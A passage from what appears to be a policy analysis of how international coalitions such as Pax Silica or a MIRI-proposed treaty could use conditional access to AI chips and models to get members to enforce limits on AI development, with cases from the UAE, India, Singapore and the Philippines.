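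MIRI's proposed treaty would offer members supervised computing clusters, which they could use to develop medicines but not to train a forbidden model. MIRI expects this offer to become more valuable as outsiders' chips wear out or go out of date and cannot be replaced. The treaty would also make leaving harder, since a departing state would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

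But the draft treaty obliges no member to join in sanctions or sabotage, so a government could run its hospitals' AI on the coalition's clusters and refuse every request to punish a defector without breaking any rule. MIRI could fix this by making access to the clusters conditional on specific duties, such as enforcing chip controls at ports and applying sanctions the treaty's Council calls for.

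### Pax Silica

The closest thing to an AI club is Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative that the United States launched in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) reproduces the founding declaration. Members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. On enforcement, they only "understand the importance of cooperation" in applying their own policies. The text doesn't define a trusted partner, set any duty that a member could fail to meet, or provide a way to check on members or suspend them.

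American officials seem to have noticed the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft State Department letter from August 2026, meant for the 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI. It described signing the Pax Silica declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Kazakhstan had prompted the letter by joining both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework within months. But the letter demanded only general loyalty and listed nothing that members had to do.

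Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that it defines the technologies and infrastructure to protect, proposes five working groups and calls for stronger enforcement of national policies. The signatories affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Such vigilance is a public good, so each of them might leave it to the others. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The ten do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, without which an embargo could hardly work.

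The benefits are almost as vague as the duties. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times found no record that Congress had provided the money or that anyone had spent it (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A smaller American project in Panama is closer to Olson's idea. It would check shipping records for signs of diversion and speed up customs for cargo that qualifies, so honest shippers would get a benefit that smugglers wouldn't. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that the project had begun.

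Membership in Pax Silica does not determine who gets chips either. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but within days a new Commerce Department rule required licences for advanced chips going there. India did better, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the promise of access in Pax Silica as a reversal of the limits India had faced under the diffusion rule. But Washington had withdrawn that rule nine months before India joined, so the promise was hardly a reward for enforcement.

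### What the Emirates gave for their chips

The United Arab Emirates offers the best evidence of what a government will do for access to AI. In 2025 the United States agreed to let it buy large numbers of Nvidia's best chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, the Emirates had to match the purchases with investment in the United States, and only data centres run by approved American operators could use the chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that G42, the main Emirati AI company, waited until November 2025 for approval to receive 35,000 of the chips.

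On 10 July 2026 Washington dropped the licence requirement for the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the country's "key role" in the war with Iran as one reason. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the decision as a reward for that help. If that is right, it is the first clear case of a government earning AI access by helping to use force against a weapons programme.

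Comparing the Emirates with their neighbours weakens that reading. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the same status, although Israel did far more of the fighting and Saudi Arabia also attacked Iran. The Commerce Department also mentioned trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years. Helping in the war may have been necessary for the Emirates to get this status, but it was not enough by itself.

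Washington also gave the reward after the help, without having publicly promised it, so a government deciding whether to join the next operation can't count on similar treatment. By ending the need for a licence, the United States gave up its easiest way to withdraw the reward, which was to refuse the next application. It would now have to rewrite its rules.

### Could the reward spread the danger?

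A coalition that rewards its members with access to advanced AI might help one of them build what the limit forbids. Civilian nuclear assistance helped some countries build nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the concern that civilian assistance encouraged the spread of weapons technology. How serious this risk is with AI would depend on what members receive.

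| What the member gets | Can the coalition take it back? | What a cheating member could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, within hours | Misuse its answers, or train another model on them |
| Computing power in a monitored site abroad | Yes, within hours | Hide forbidden work among ordinary work |
| Chips on its own soil | No, though the coalition can stop new sales | Train a forbidden model |
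| A model's weights | No | Copy, alter and pass on the model |

Access over the internet is safer to offer than hardware and easier to suspend, so a coalition has good reason to offer it first. The Emirati deal has moved the other way, from chips under American operators to chips that approved local companies can import freely. Recipient governments prefer hardware because nobody can switch it off from abroad.

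### Rival suppliers and doubtful threats

China is the obvious alternative supplier to an American-led club, and Kazakhstan has shown that a country can try to belong to both camps. Suppose a government values access to American AI at 10 and Chinese AI at 7. The club then offers it only 3 more, which is less than the 4 it would lose by imposing sanctions. Tighter checks on members would not help, because the government would rather stay out. Conditional access is much stronger if the United States and China run the club together, because no other country could match what they withheld. It is weakest when the limits are being enforced against one of them. Middle powers trying to stop an American project would have little AI of their own to offer, though they could reserve memory chips and lithography machines for one another.

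Openly available models also make it harder to exclude those who don't help enforce, because anybody can download them. A strict limit on AI development would make this worse at first. If the best restricted models stopped improving, open ones would catch up unless the limit also held back open developers. Access to computing power would remain useful as a reward for longer, because chips are physical and can't be downloaded.

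Even without a rival supplier, a government might doubt that the coalition would suspend its access. South Korea, for example, could reasonably doubt it because the other members need its memory chips. If a government thinks there is a 70% chance that the coalition will notice its shirking, and a 50% chance that the coalition will then act, it faces a 35% chance of losing access. Since access is worth 10, its expected loss is 3.5, which is less than the 4 it saves, so it will shirk. The coalition could ask every member for a deposit on joining. If the deposit were worth 5, a 35% chance of losing both the deposit and access would be an expected loss of 5.25, which is more than the 4 saved.

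Washington's June 2026 order on two Anthropic models showed that it can cut off access to AI overnight. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). That may well be true, but Japan and Australia lost access along with countries that had promised nothing. A selective incentive has to depend on what each government does. Governments that can lose access however they behave have less reason to help enforce.

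### Poorer countries

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle". China has an obvious interest in that argument, but a club puts particular pressure on countries with few alternatives. In the Philippines, American and Filipino officials plan a 16-square-kilometre industrial zone under Pax Silica. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* cites estimates from a Philippine Senate hearing of 200,000 jobs and about $70 billion of investment over ten years. A government that expects so much from one partner could hardly refuse to join that partner's sanctions, even if it thought them unwise.

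The Montreal Protocol handled this problem better than the nuclear treaty did. India and China stayed out at first because substitutes for the banned chemicals would have been expensive for them. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra costs of poorer countries, starting at $160 million over three years and rising to $240 million if India and China joined. Both did within two years. An AI club could likewise keep its trade restriction and have richer members compensate poorer ones for the trade they gave up.

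The coalition could also exempt hospitals and other essential services from any suspension, so that patients would not suffer for their government's decisions. The exemption would weaken the penalty. If essential services made up 3 of the 10 that a member gains, a shirker would have only 7 to lose, and the chance of losing it would have to be above 57%, instead of 40%, to deter shirking. A coalition with good monitoring could meet that higher threshold.
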